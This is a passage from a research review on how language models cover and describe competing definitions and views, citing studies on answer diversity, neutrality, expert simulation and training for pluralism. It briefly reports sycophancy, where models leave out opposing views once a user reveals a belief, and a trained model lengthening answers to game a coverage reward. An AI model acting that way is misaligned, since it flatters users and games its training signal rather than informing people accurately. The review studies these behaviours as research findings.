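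The eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and most of their developers have since replaced them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later tested three newer models on the political questions, using another model to predict how participants would have rated the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, Grok 4 scored 0.35 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, compared with 0.20 to 0.33 for the older models by the same method. These scores show no clear progress, though the three newer models are no longer the latest either.

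### What models give by default and on request

Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked models for a proof ten times and got only Euclid's. They also asked ten models to write about a well-known physicist. Over thousands of answers, the models named 70 of the 1,077 physicists on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. All 100 short articles by Meta's Llama 4 were about Stephen Hawking.

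All these answers are acceptable. The researchers are concerned with epistemic diversity, their term for the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model makes available. They distinguish the range users see by default from the range users can get by asking for more.

One of their two main experiments covered six professions, including chemists, poets and women philosophers. The researchers used six prompts for each, such as "Write a short poem about a well-known chemist", and tried four ways of getting ten answers to each prompt. The table shows how many different people each model named across all 36 prompts, averaged over the ten models.

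| How the researchers asked | Different people named |
|---|---|
| The same prompt in ten separate conversations | 54 |
| Ten separate conversations, each ruling out people already named | 130 |
| One conversation, with nine requests for a different person | 136 |
| One request for ten answers at once | 107 |

The models could therefore name many more suitable people than they did by default, and an ordinary follow-up question elicited them as well as a systematic search did. Raising Gemini 3 Flash's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, changed the prose but usually not the person it named. Two users could likewise get differently worded definitions of "consciousness" that express the same sense.

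Asking a model for more answers can also produce invalid ones. When the researchers kept ruling out earlier answers for 100 rounds, 71% of the names from Qwen 2.5, a small model, were invalid. For example, it listed Aristotle as a woman philosopher. A model pressed for a tenth definition of "consciousness" might similarly invent one.

In the other experiment, each model proved nine mathematical results ten times. Most models used only a few methods, which sometimes differed between models. For Fermat's little theorem, OpenAI's models usually derived the result from a more general theorem of Euler's, while Google's used induction, which proves a statement for one number and then shows that it carries over from each number to the next. A student's choice of chatbot would affect which method she learned.

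The low coverage of Wikipedia's lists matters less for definitions than it may seem. Nobody who asks about a physicist wants all 1,077, and the prompt asks for only one. "What is consciousness?" has a handful of common answers, and a model can give them all at once. The gap between what a model gives by default and what it can produce on request probably applies to definitions too, since a model that can give several senses of a word may habitually give the same one. A user who suspects there are others could then get them by asking.

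Most of the ten models were small or already old. The newest, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from December 2025.

### Whether variety is growing

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. They chose 30 general topics, such as democracy and free speech, and 125 people and events from 12 countries. They asked about each one with 200 different prompts, such as a request for an essay. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that meant the same thing.

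To measure diversity, the researchers used a formula that ecologists apply to species:

D = exp(−Σ p · ln p)

Here p is the share of claims that belong to one group. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If it defines "consciousness" as awareness 70% of the time, as subjective experience 20% of the time and as wakefulness 10% of the time, D is about 2.2, so its answers are about as varied as if it used slightly more than two definitions equally often. Because larger samples turn up more rare claims, the researchers also reduced the samples so that each captured about the same proportion of what its model would say.

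Diversity rose over time in the models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not in Alibaba's Qwen models. GPT-5 had the highest average D of the models, at 2,621. The top 40 Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, about 19% higher, and the researchers think this understates the gap. Giving models web pages to draw on made their claims more varied. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text.

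This rise seems to conflict with Kirsten and colleagues' results. They tested an older and a newer model from each of five developers, and in four of the five pairs the newer model named fewer people by default. Gemini 2.5 Flash named an average of 3.5 people in ten answers to the same prompt, while Gemini 3 Flash named 1.9. The difference between OpenAI's two models could be due to chance, and some of the other pairs differed in size as well as age.

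The two teams also measured different things. Wright and colleagues varied the prompt 200 times and counted every claim the model made, whereas Kirsten and colleagues repeated each prompt word for word and counted only the main person in each answer. A newer model might make a wider range of claims about physics when the questions vary, yet still write about Einstein every time it gets the same question. Both teams also found that models leave out much that is easy to find on the web, so a model can be more varied than its predecessors and still be narrow.

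Asking a model the same question repeatedly is the more relevant test for disputed definitions, because many people type nearly the same few words when they look up a definition. The claims that Wright and colleagues counted also include dates, names and events, so a response about democracy could contain more claims than an older model's without containing another definition.

They also matched the models' claims about eight countries to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and the local ones significantly more for none. The researchers asked their questions in English, but so do many people who want to know how others use a word. The answers these people get could easily omit a sense that is common only in another language.

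### Whether different models give the same answer

Someone who doubts a chatbot's definition might ask a second chatbot, but this helps only if the two can give different answers. Liwei Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

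In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. About 81% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest were spread across pickpockets, glaciers, candles and many other things, with no second cluster. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. In one set of the original team's data, 90% of the answers used a river and 3% used weaving.

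Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how the original team measured similarity. That method turns each answer into a list of numbers and treats two answers as alike if their lists have a similarity score of at least 0.8. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also passed this mark, only because both answers responded to the same request. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity may remain. Wright and colleagues give an example from a similar measure, where "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" scores 0.94 against the same sentence with "not" in it. Rival definitions often differ by a word or two, so this kind of measure could easily treat them as the same.

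Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real, but they do not dispute that one metaphor dominates, which matters most to someone who asks only once. If definitions follow the same pattern, users will usually get the most common definition whichever chatbot they try. Models also gave rarer metaphors, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Although the prompt asked for one metaphor, 132 of the 750 answers gave several, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. Those five might also be more likely to list several senses of a word.

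Asking a second model can help. Together, the eight models that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested covered 69% of the viewpoints, while no single model covered much more than 40%.

### When the user has revealed a belief

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models also cover fewer views when the prompt reveals the user's own belief, mainly because their answers leave out opposing views. Researchers call this kind of deference to the user sycophancy. To measure coverage, the team collected about 1,200 discussions from Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. They split the comments into single opinions, grouped similar ones, and used a model to check which groups another model's answers covered.

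Giving models the user's belief also affected how they judged other people's opinions. In one test, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions from a discussion fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when it was given the user's belief.

The automatic check for coverage agreed with human judges on 80% of a sample of 100 pairs. Most of its errors came from accepting an opinion that was subtly different from the right one. Mundada and colleagues point out that these errors should affect all the models alike, so they probably don't explain the fall. A reviewer objected that the team had counted the views covered across several answers, although a user normally sees only one. The team also accepts that Reddit's users are not typical of the public.

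If definitions work the same way, a user who writes "Consciousness is obviously just brain activity, so what does the word mean?" may get fewer senses than one who asks only what the word means. This is a problem for the view that a definition should depend on the user's purpose. A chatbot needs context, such as that the user is a nurse filling in a chart, but the message that provides it may also contain her opinions.

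### Hate speech, democracy and disputed facts

A model also uses definitions that it never states. Researchers can roughly infer its definition of "hate speech" from which posts it labels as hate speech and which it doesn't. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite two studies, by Melis and colleagues and by Fasching and colleagues, as finding that different models have distinct implicit definitions of the term. For instance, two models might give the same definition when asked, but one might count abuse of any group, including bankers, while the other counts only abuse based on things like race or religion.

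A website that replaced one of these models with the other could change what its users may post without changing its policy. But different labels don't prove that the models have different definitions. They could share a definition and still disagree about borderline posts, much as the judges in He and colleagues' study disagreed when applying the same rule.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also make a claim that comes closer to a count of definitions. They write that models offer only "a small set of generic descriptions" of concepts such as democracy and free speech, while rarer but reasonable interpretations effectively disappear. They credit this to Wright, apparently referring to a chart by Wright and colleagues that shows the five most common groups of claims about each of four topics: democracy, free speech, the Berlin Wall and K-pop.

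The chart gives this claim little support. It shows that the most common claims about each topic are broad, and that the fifth most common group is about half the size of the first. But these are claims about democracy, not necessarily definitions of it, and a drop by half across five groups doesn't mean that rarer claims disappear. The same study found thousands of different claims per topic. We don't yet know how many meanings of "democracy" these models offer, but Wright and colleagues have released their data, so someone could pick out the claims that define democracy and count how many conceptions they contain.

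Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted viewpoints on free speech and found that even the best model covered only half of them, which is slightly better evidence that models leave things out. But those viewpoints were opinions about policy rather than definitions, and two people who agree on what free speech is can still disagree about how much of it to allow.

A model could also leave out a rival definition but warn that one exists. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested whether four models would acknowledge disputes over facts, using 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, the database run by Wikipedia's parent organisation. None of the models did so reliably, and letting them reason before answering did more harm than good. This is worrying for definitions, because a confident one-line answer hides a dispute about a word just as well as one about a fact. But models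 may mention disputes about the meaning of "consciousness" more often, because these are much better known than most disputes in a database.

### How far these results apply to definitions

Wright and colleagues' topics include artificial intelligence, but not consciousness, intelligence or alignment. The other tests mostly concern opinions, people, proofs and metaphors, so they don't show how many definitions a model would give for any of these three words. A score of 0.4 for covering opinions doesn't mean a model gives 40% of a word's definitions. A word usually has fewer common senses than a political question has viewpoints, and a model can describe a sense in one sentence, whether or not anyone feels represented by it.

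The effect of asking for more seems most likely to carry over, because both Kirsten's and Schaeffer's teams found it using quite different tasks. The effect of revealing a belief probably carries over to words like "racism", where choosing a definition is close to taking a side. It may be weaker for "hallucination", because few users have strong opinions about it.

Researchers could test directly, and with little effort, how many definitions current models offer. They could ask models what "consciousness" means, using fifty wordings of the question, and count how many of its four common senses (wakefulness, awareness, self-awareness and subjective experience) each first answer includes. They could then ask whether the word has other meanings, and repeat the test with an added sentence that reveals the user's opinion. Scorers should not count a theory, such as integrated information theory,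 as a sense.

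## Whether models can describe a disagreement accurately

A chatbot that lists four senses of "consciousness" can still mislead its user. It may include a sense that nobody uses, describe one so badly that its supporters would reject the description, or present a rare sense as a common one. Researchers have tested models for all of these faults, though mostly with facts and opinions instead of definitions. They have done the least work on whether models accurately report how common a view is.

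### Noticing that sources conflict

According to one sentence on Wikipedia in February 2024, three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, but according to another, only two do. In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) wrote 253 questions about contradictions like this one, which they found through the warning tags that editors attach to inconsistent passages. Developers usually remove these tags before training, so models are trained on both claims without the warning.

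The researchers gave models a question and both passages. An answer counted as correct only if it included both claims, made clear that they conflict, and did not favour either. Even when told to take account of conflicting information, GPT-4 was correct on only 15% of the questions. Most of its other answers gave only one claim, or gave both but preferred one. Meta's Llama 3 scored 46% with the same instruction. Llama 3 marked all the answers, including its own, but people who marked a sample of 48 questions gave these two models scores similar to the ones Llama 3 gave.

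When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether the passages in the sample contradicted each other, it found and explained the conflict about 88% of the time, even though it had left the conflict out of its earlier answers. But when they edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as consistent and made up conflicts in the rest.

These models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The made-up conflicts are still a useful warning, because two definitions can differ without contradicting each other, unlike two counts of monks. If a developer trains a model to report every conflict, it may tell users that nurses and philosophers disagree about "conscious" when they only use the word differently.

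### Telling one view from another

A model also has to recognise when two sentences express the same view. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 short arguments about 100 controversial claims from the debate website Kialo and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in five ways in the style of Reddit comments. They then combined several of these passages and asked 12 models how many different opinions the text contained.

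The best model counted the opinions in a text correctly 36% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 29% of the time. All 12 models failed on 47 of the texts, and about 72% of their answers to these were too high. One text about schooling contained eight passages but only four opinions, because four of the passages said in different words that schools harm pupils' mental health by making them conform. Critch's critics think he similarly counted different wordings of the same idea separately when he found 17 meanings of "consciousness". A model that does this might present "awareness", "noticing things" and "being aware of one's surroundings" as three competing definitions.

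People gave the right number only 44% of the time, however, and on average their answers were slightly further from it than GPT-4o mini's. This suggests that many of the texts had no obvious right number. In another task, models had to match a passage to the argument it came from. One passage said that trophy hunting funds conservation and supports local communities. The official answer was the argument about conservation, but the list also included one about local communities, so choosing that one was an understandable mistake. Models rarely confused arguments for a claim with arguments against it.

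The models' trouble with concessions is more worrying. The researchers asked whether a text was, on balance, for or against a claim. GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and people 86%. Of the 34 texts that every model got wrong, 20 conceded a point before arguing the opposite. For example, some admitted that legal cannabis might bring health risks, then argued that legalisation would shrink the black market and send fewer people to prison. The models often took these texts as arguments against legalisation.

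People who write about disputed definitions often acknowledge a rival definition before giving their own. An author might write, "Although psychologists often treat intelligence as whatever the tests measure, it is better understood as the ability to learn." A model that misread this sentence could list both definitions correctly but name the author as a supporter of the one she rejects.

### Describing each view fairly

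Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether models can apply the part of Wikipedia's neutrality rule that concerns biased wording. They used text that Wikipedia's editors had judged biased and rewritten. Three models saw either the old version or the new one and had to say whether it was biased. The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The best combination of model and instructions reached about 64%, and including the text of the rule made no significant difference.

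The models also made different kinds of errors. When given no examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, although only half were. Mistral Medium more often missed the bias.

GPT-4 wrongly flagged a passage for stating an opinion as fact when the passage only reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. This mistake is especially relevant to disputed definitions, because a fair account of one contains many such reports. For example, it might say that Ayn Rand called concern with one's own interests the exact meaning of "selfishness". A model that can't distinguish this report from an endorsement may soften the wording until readers no longer learn what Rand claimed.

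The low scores partly reflect how hard the task is. In an earlier study, people asked to find the single biased word in a sentence from Wikipedia succeeded only 37% of the time. Each "right" answer also depends on one editor's decision, and another editor might have disagreed.

Ashkinaze and colleagues then had GPT-4 rewrite 200 of the biased passages. It removed 79% of the words the editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it removed. GPT-4 changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' four, and added more than it deleted, while the editors did the reverse. In one case, an editor deleted only the word "unfortunately", and GPT-4 deleted it too but made many other changes.

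Only some of GPT-4's changes were improvements. In one version, it changed a statement that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "claims to treat". The editor had changed it to "treats", which sounds even more certain than the original. But when GPT-4 removed the word "noted" from a description of a photographer, it added a long phrase that the researchers considered just as biased.

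The researchers also asked 147 Americans to compare the rewrites without knowing who had written them. The raters chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral about 70% of the time, and usually found it more fluent. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that this fluency influenced the judgments of neutrality. The raters also had no sources to check, so they could judge only how neutral a passage sounded. If a model adds "according to most philosophers" to a definition, the sentence sounds more neutral whether or not most philosophers agree.

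A description can also be neutral but too vague to do a view justice. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays by models from several leading developers with people's essays on the same debate questions. The models more often used general, hedged arguments, while people more often used concrete ones specific to the topic. For example, "Some people emphasise subjective experience" is a neutral but vague description of Nagel's view. A reader who also learns about his example of the bat can see why anyone would define consciousness that way.

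### Staying neutral as a judge

A model that describes both sides of a dispute well may still favor one when it has to judge between them. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that people disagree about, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether Adam and Eve really existed. The models were mostly neutral about controversial issues, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems when they answered directly and could call a question debatable. They were much more likely to pick a winner when they had to compare two short answers arguing for opposite sides, even though they could declare a tie.

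A judge can pick a winner without taking a side, since the same model wrote both answers and may have argued one better. The researchers found that the judges gave a lot of weight to reasoning and presentation. But some patterns in their verdicts look more like opinions. The judges tended to favour "no" when the scientific evidence was mixed, for example on whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. In debates between models, the choice of debaters made little difference to how often a judge declared a tie.

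Whether the direct answers were neutral also depended on how the question was worded. In a preliminary test without a neutral option, GPT-4o often chose a side. People who ask a chatbot "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" or "Is this chatbot conscious?" don't usually offer a neutral option either.

The judges' preferences matter because developers use models as judges when they train other models, as Anthropic did in constitutional AI. Suppose a judge tends to prefer answers that define intelligence as achieving goals over answers that define it as learning efficiently. The model in training will learn to give the first definition, even if the judge would call the question debatable when asked directly. So a developer who wants a model to set out both definitions has to tell the judge to reward answers that do so, not just ask it which answer is better.

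Radharapu and colleagues think a model need not be neutral on every question people disagree about. Alcohol laws differ by country, for instance, and a developer may want a model to take a definite position in each one.

### Knowing how many experts hold a view

A model could describe every definition fairly and still give a false impression of how much support each one has. One test is to ask a model what share of experts hold a view, then compare its answer with a survey. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) describes a similar test of people, in which a survey asked researchers in language technology for their own opinions and for their guesses about their colleagues' opinions. It followed the example of a 2009 survey of philosophers.

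Few studies come close to testing whether models can describe a disagreement accurately. *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, from Northeastern University, reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave several models a 2020 survey of philosophers, but he wanted the models' own views. Most of the other evidence comes from studies in which models impersonate experts.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, used a survey about whether science describes the world as it really is. In the survey, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. For each participant, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to answer as a person with the same background. The philosophers' backgrounds included their stated position in the debate, but the physicists' included only facts such as their field and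 years of experience. The survey came out after GPT-3.5, so the model could not have memorised the results.

The simulated average ratings were close to the real ones. Across the 30 statements, they differed by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. The largest error was about 25 points, on whether general relativity is only a tool for making predictions.

The simulation was much worse at showing disagreement. Real physicists' ratings were spread evenly over the whole scale for some statements and bunched at one end for many others, while the simulated ratings nearly always clustered around a middle value. If half of a field rates a definition at 10 and the other half at 90, a model that has everyone rate it at 50 gets the average exactly right but doesn't show that the field is divided.

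*The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* reports a similar result for 277 professional philosophers. The variance of their answers (how spread out they were) averaged 0.071 per question, compared with 0.020 to 0.040 for the models that impersonated them. The models also exaggerated the differences between specialists and other philosophers. Philosophers of biology were about 11 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to hold a biological view of what makes someone the same person over time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models predicted a difference of 43 points.

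A model that exaggerates specialist views could easily do so when explaining definitions, producing many sentences like "Doctors use 'conscious' to mean 'awake', but philosophers use it to mean 'having experiences'". This sentence is helpful, but it may make each profession sound more united than it is. In research on the general public, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) similarly finds that models given a person's demographic details tend to answer with that group's stereotypical opinion, and that minority opinions within the group can disappear.

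Small groups of experts are even harder for models to imitate. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compares models with six security experts. The experts disagreed widely among themselves, and the models gave inconsistent answers when asked again. The models did not match the experts well, either individually or as a group.

Impersonation is only indirect evidence, though. A model that plays 277 philosophers badly might still describe accurately how their opinions divide when a user asks. The published results may be in its training data, and a user who wants accurate proportions doesn't care whether the model reproduces them from that data or infers them. But hardly anyone has surveyed experts about definitions, so for most words the model has to estimate support for each definition from what people have written.

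*Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) examines whether models can describe the dispute among physicists over how high-temperature superconductors work. These materials conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures that are unusually high for superconductors. The paper reports that models could, to some degree, recover a coherent picture of which explanations the literature supports, and that this picture varied with the type of material and changed as new discoveries were made. The research team had difficulty agreeing on how to weigh the evidence, so they had no agreed answer to mark the models' work against. They also caution that citations are not necessarily a guide to what is true.

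When a model estimates how common a definition of "consciousness" or "hallucination" is, it needs to give a field and a date, because neurologists may differ from philosophers and the definition most researchers used in 2015 may not be the one most use now. Without those details, a reader can't check a claim about what "most experts" think.

A direct test would be fairly easy for the few questions that surveys cover. Someone could ask current models what share of consciousness researchers consider integrated information theory promising, and compare the answers with the survey in which almost half did. Asking the same question about a less popular theory would show whether the models' answers reflect the difference in support or are "about half" for every theory.

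### Training models to cover more views

If models leave out or flatten views, developers can try to train them not to. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes a method that rewards a model for covering a list of reference views. The researchers started with a collection of social situations, each with views that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five views. They first trained small models on about 16,000 example answers, and then used a further stage of training:

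1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, each with a list of views and a summary.
2. A program matches the views in each answer to the reference views. Each reference view can match only one view in the answer, so the model can't score twice by rewording it.
3. The answer earns up to 1.5 points for covering the reference views, up to 0.3 for making its own views distinct, and up to 0.2 for following the right layout.
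4. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable.

The points for distinctness turned out to be important. Without them, the model kept making its answers longer in search of more matches.

The researchers trained four models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The table compares two of them with their untrained versions and with the much larger GPT-5.4. The untrained models were told to give several perspectives, but the trained ones were not. The first score, from the researchers' own test, estimates how fully an answer expresses the reference views. The second comes from an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' coverage test, in which a model predicts how people would have rated the answers.

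| Model | Researchers' own test (out of 100) | Outside test (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training helped on both tests, but far more on the researchers' own, where the reference views came from the same collection as the training examples. The two small models beat GPT-5.4 only on this test, so part of the gain must come from learning what kind of view the collection contains. The 8-billion-parameter model's result on the outside test is still impressive, since it nearly matches a far larger model without needing to be told to give several views.

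The reward measures coverage but not validity, in Wu and Bodhwani's terms. If it were applied to definitions, an answer that added two invented senses to three real ones would lose no points as long as all five were distinct. Developers could fix this by subtracting points for senses that match nothing on the list, but this would also penalize a model for finding a real sense that the list had missed.

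Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google (2025) adapted Wikipedia's neutrality rule for chatbots in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. They focused on how models express views rather than how many views they cover. Four writers with different backgrounds produced 300 answers to questions on 89 sensitive topics, such as whether to lower the US drinking age. The writers criticised and revised each other's work, and wrote some one-sided answers on purpose. Other people then rated each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5.

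The researchers trained PaLM 2, an older Google model, on the 132 best answers. They used all 300 answers to train a second model to predict the ratings, then rewarded PaLM 2 for answers with high predicted ratings. Throughout, they adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which kept the model from fitting the 300 examples too closely.

With suitable instructions but no training, about 80% of PaLM 2's answers counted as neutral. Training on the best answers raised this to 97%, and the reward stage raised it to 99%. The reward stage made a bigger difference to quality, raising the share of answers with supporting details from 60% to 85% and the share that avoided oversimplifying from 69% to 91%. The model did as well on 30 new topics as on its training topics. Gemini 1.5, another Google model, scored the answers for neutrality, and it agreed with the human ratings on 95% of the original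 examples.

None of these scores measures whether an answer is true. In one of the paper's sample answers, the fully trained model says in a neutral tone that the US Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that drawing electoral districts to favour a party is not unconstitutional. The court actually ruled that federal courts can't decide such cases.

Hoffmann and colleagues also dropped part of Wikipedia's rule. Because they wanted people on every side to feel represented, they let writers present scientific studies and widely held moral or spiritual beliefs on an equal footing. They avoided the worst cases of false balance by leaving out topics on which scientists agree. Equal treatment is reasonable for the drinking age, where much of the dispute is about values, but less suitable for "hallucination", where 23 of 24 researchers gave the same answer to a question about the word's meaning. A model trained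 this way might present the two answers as equals. To train a model to reflect the difference in support, developers would need examples that state how much support each definition has, which would require surveying experts first.

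## What one definition or several does to readers and to later sources

Even if a developer surveys experts and trains a model to report how many of them use each definition, readers may not absorb the numbers. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in journalism, where quoting one expert from each side can make experts seem evenly split when most of them agree.

### Balanced quotations and expert agreement

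Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave all participants a table showing how many experts held each view, so everyone had the figures they needed to judge how far the experts agreed. Some saw only the table, while others also read a short comment from each side and an explanation of how he had chosen the comments.

In three of the experiments, the experts were film critics. Americans recruited online estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, from 0 to 100. The critics largely agreed that five were good and were more divided about the other five. People who also read the most positive and most negative reviews distinguished less sharply between the two sets of films. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations in an experiment with 184 people, 0.35 in one with 275, and 0.59 in a third with 281, where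 participants had to rate each review and so could not skip it. In the third experiment, reading the reviews lowered the average estimate for the good films from 88.9 to 84.0 and hardly changed the estimate for the others.

In another experiment, 393 people each saw how a panel of economists had judged one of four statements. The economists' opinions were lopsided on some statements and divided on others. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. But only 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed. Reading a comment from each side made people perceive less agreement on the lopsided statements, and made them less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those statements to guide government policy. The comments made little difference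 to how much agreement people perceived on the divided statements.

These effects were fairly small. The effect on perceived agreement accounted for about 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. When Koehler asked people to predict how many of 20 more economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no statistically significant effect. Readers may have used the percentages when they needed a number but still come away with a vague impression that the experts were divided.

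In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when a mainstream view accompanied it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. The drop disappeared among people who then read a statement about where most experts stand, and some of their estimates and beliefs rose. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), Imundo and Rapp think such statements let journalists report fringe views without making a consensus look controversial.

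This is consistent with Koehler's result, because everyone in his experiments saw the numbers. He measured the distortion that remained when people had them, not how much they reduced it. In pooled results from 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, reading a statement of the scientific consensus raised people's estimate of that consensus by about 0.55 standard deviations, but their own belief in the scientific fact by only 0.12.

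### From expert opinion to definitions

A chatbot that gives two definitions of "hallucination" one sentence each could make researchers look more divided than they are, even if it adds that 23 of 24 surveyed researchers favored the same one. It would do better to say that nearly all of them agree, then briefly mention the other usage. Order may also matter, since people in Koehler's economics experiment were more willing to base policy on the experts' views when the comment from the expert who agreed came first.

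Listing several definitions probably does less harm with "consciousness", because researchers do disagree about what the word means. In Koehler's study, balanced comments hardly changed how much agreement people saw on questions that divided the economists.

The comparison with climate change is limited, because climate scientists' agreement is evidence about the climate, which would be warming whatever they thought. A definition that reports usage describes only how people use the word. If nearly all researchers use "hallucination" in one sense, that is what the word means among them. A misleading list of definitions can therefore give readers a false idea of who uses the word and how, but not necessarily of anything else.

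Imundo and Rapp could count a stronger belief in climate change as an improvement because the evidence supports it, but a statement of majority opinion about what "democracy" means could itself mislead. If a chatbot says that most people define democracy as majority rule, and a reader then abandons her view that it requires continuous participation, she has mistaken the definition's popularity for a reason to adopt it.

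Readers might also mistake a difference in usage, such as that between a nurse's "conscious" and a philosopher's, for a disagreement. Koehler's experiments did not test for this, but he found that people who had read opposing reviews of ten films rated agreement among critics in general about one standard deviation lower than people who saw only the tables. Their ratings were partly an accurate reflection of the twenty clashing excerpts they had just read. Still, someone who gets rival definitions for every word she looks up could conclude that experts rarely agree about what words mean.

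### Trust in answers that give both sides

Research on how people respond to chatbots' answers has mostly measured trust and perceived bias. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and both Democrats and Republicans saw this slant.

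One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers thought the answer leaned left. A Google model answering neutrally gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that there was no widespread consensus. In general, when the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and higher in quality. People were also more likely to trust those answers and to consider using the model.

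This is encouraging for the view that a model should set out competing definitions, but the instruction also led the neutral answers to use more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex", so people may have been responding to the tone. Trust is also a poor measure of an answer's quality. Hall points out that an answer can seem neutral without being accurate, or the reverse, and that neutrality might favour the status quo.

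Trust also doesn't show whether readers understood the answer. Nobody seems to have given some people one definition of a disputed word and others several, then tested how well each group understood the word. In a good test, everyone would read a hospital report and a passage by Nagel, then explain what "conscious" means in each. People who had seen only the medical definition should do well on the report and badly on the Nagel passage. If people who had seen four definitions did badly on both, the list would have confused them, however much they trusted it.

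### How a chatbot's definition reaches later chatbots

A language model's definition can affect people who never saw its original answer. A blogger or a Wikipedia editor may paste it into a page, which other websites copy. Researchers may publish data that a model has labelled using its own definition. Developers then train the next model on these pages and datasets. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat the definition much sooner.

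Whether this loop narrows a word's meaning depends on how strongly chatbots favour the most common definition and how much text people still write themselves. If a word has two definitions and one accounts for 60% of its use, a chatbot that squares both shares and rescales them to total 100% will give that definition in 69% of its answers. The table shows the definition's share of new text if each chatbot learns only from the previous round's text. In the right-hand column, people write half of the new text and keep using the definition 60% of the time.

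| Round | Chatbots write all the new text | Chatbots write half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 84% | 68% |
| 3 | 96% | 71% |
| 4 | Over 99% | 73% |
| Long run | 100% | 75% |

When people write half the text, a quarter of all the text still uses the rarer definition, but the chatbots eventually give that definition in only 10% of their answers. If the chatbots reproduced the shares exactly, neither column would change on average. The right-hand column may also overstate how much the rarer definition is used, since people who learn a word from a chatbot may stop using that definition.

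This is a calculation rather than a measurement. Researchers have studied parts of the loop, but nobody seems to have followed one definition through the whole of it. There is good evidence, though, that text written with models' help is now common. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) cites an analysis of 14 million published abstracts, which estimated that models had helped with at least 10% of those from 2024. It also cites evidence that model-written text has become more common in new Wikipedia articles.

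### What Wikipedia editors do with a model's text

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 16 Wikipedia editors who had used models in their editing. Their experience ranged from about ten edits to more than 159,000.

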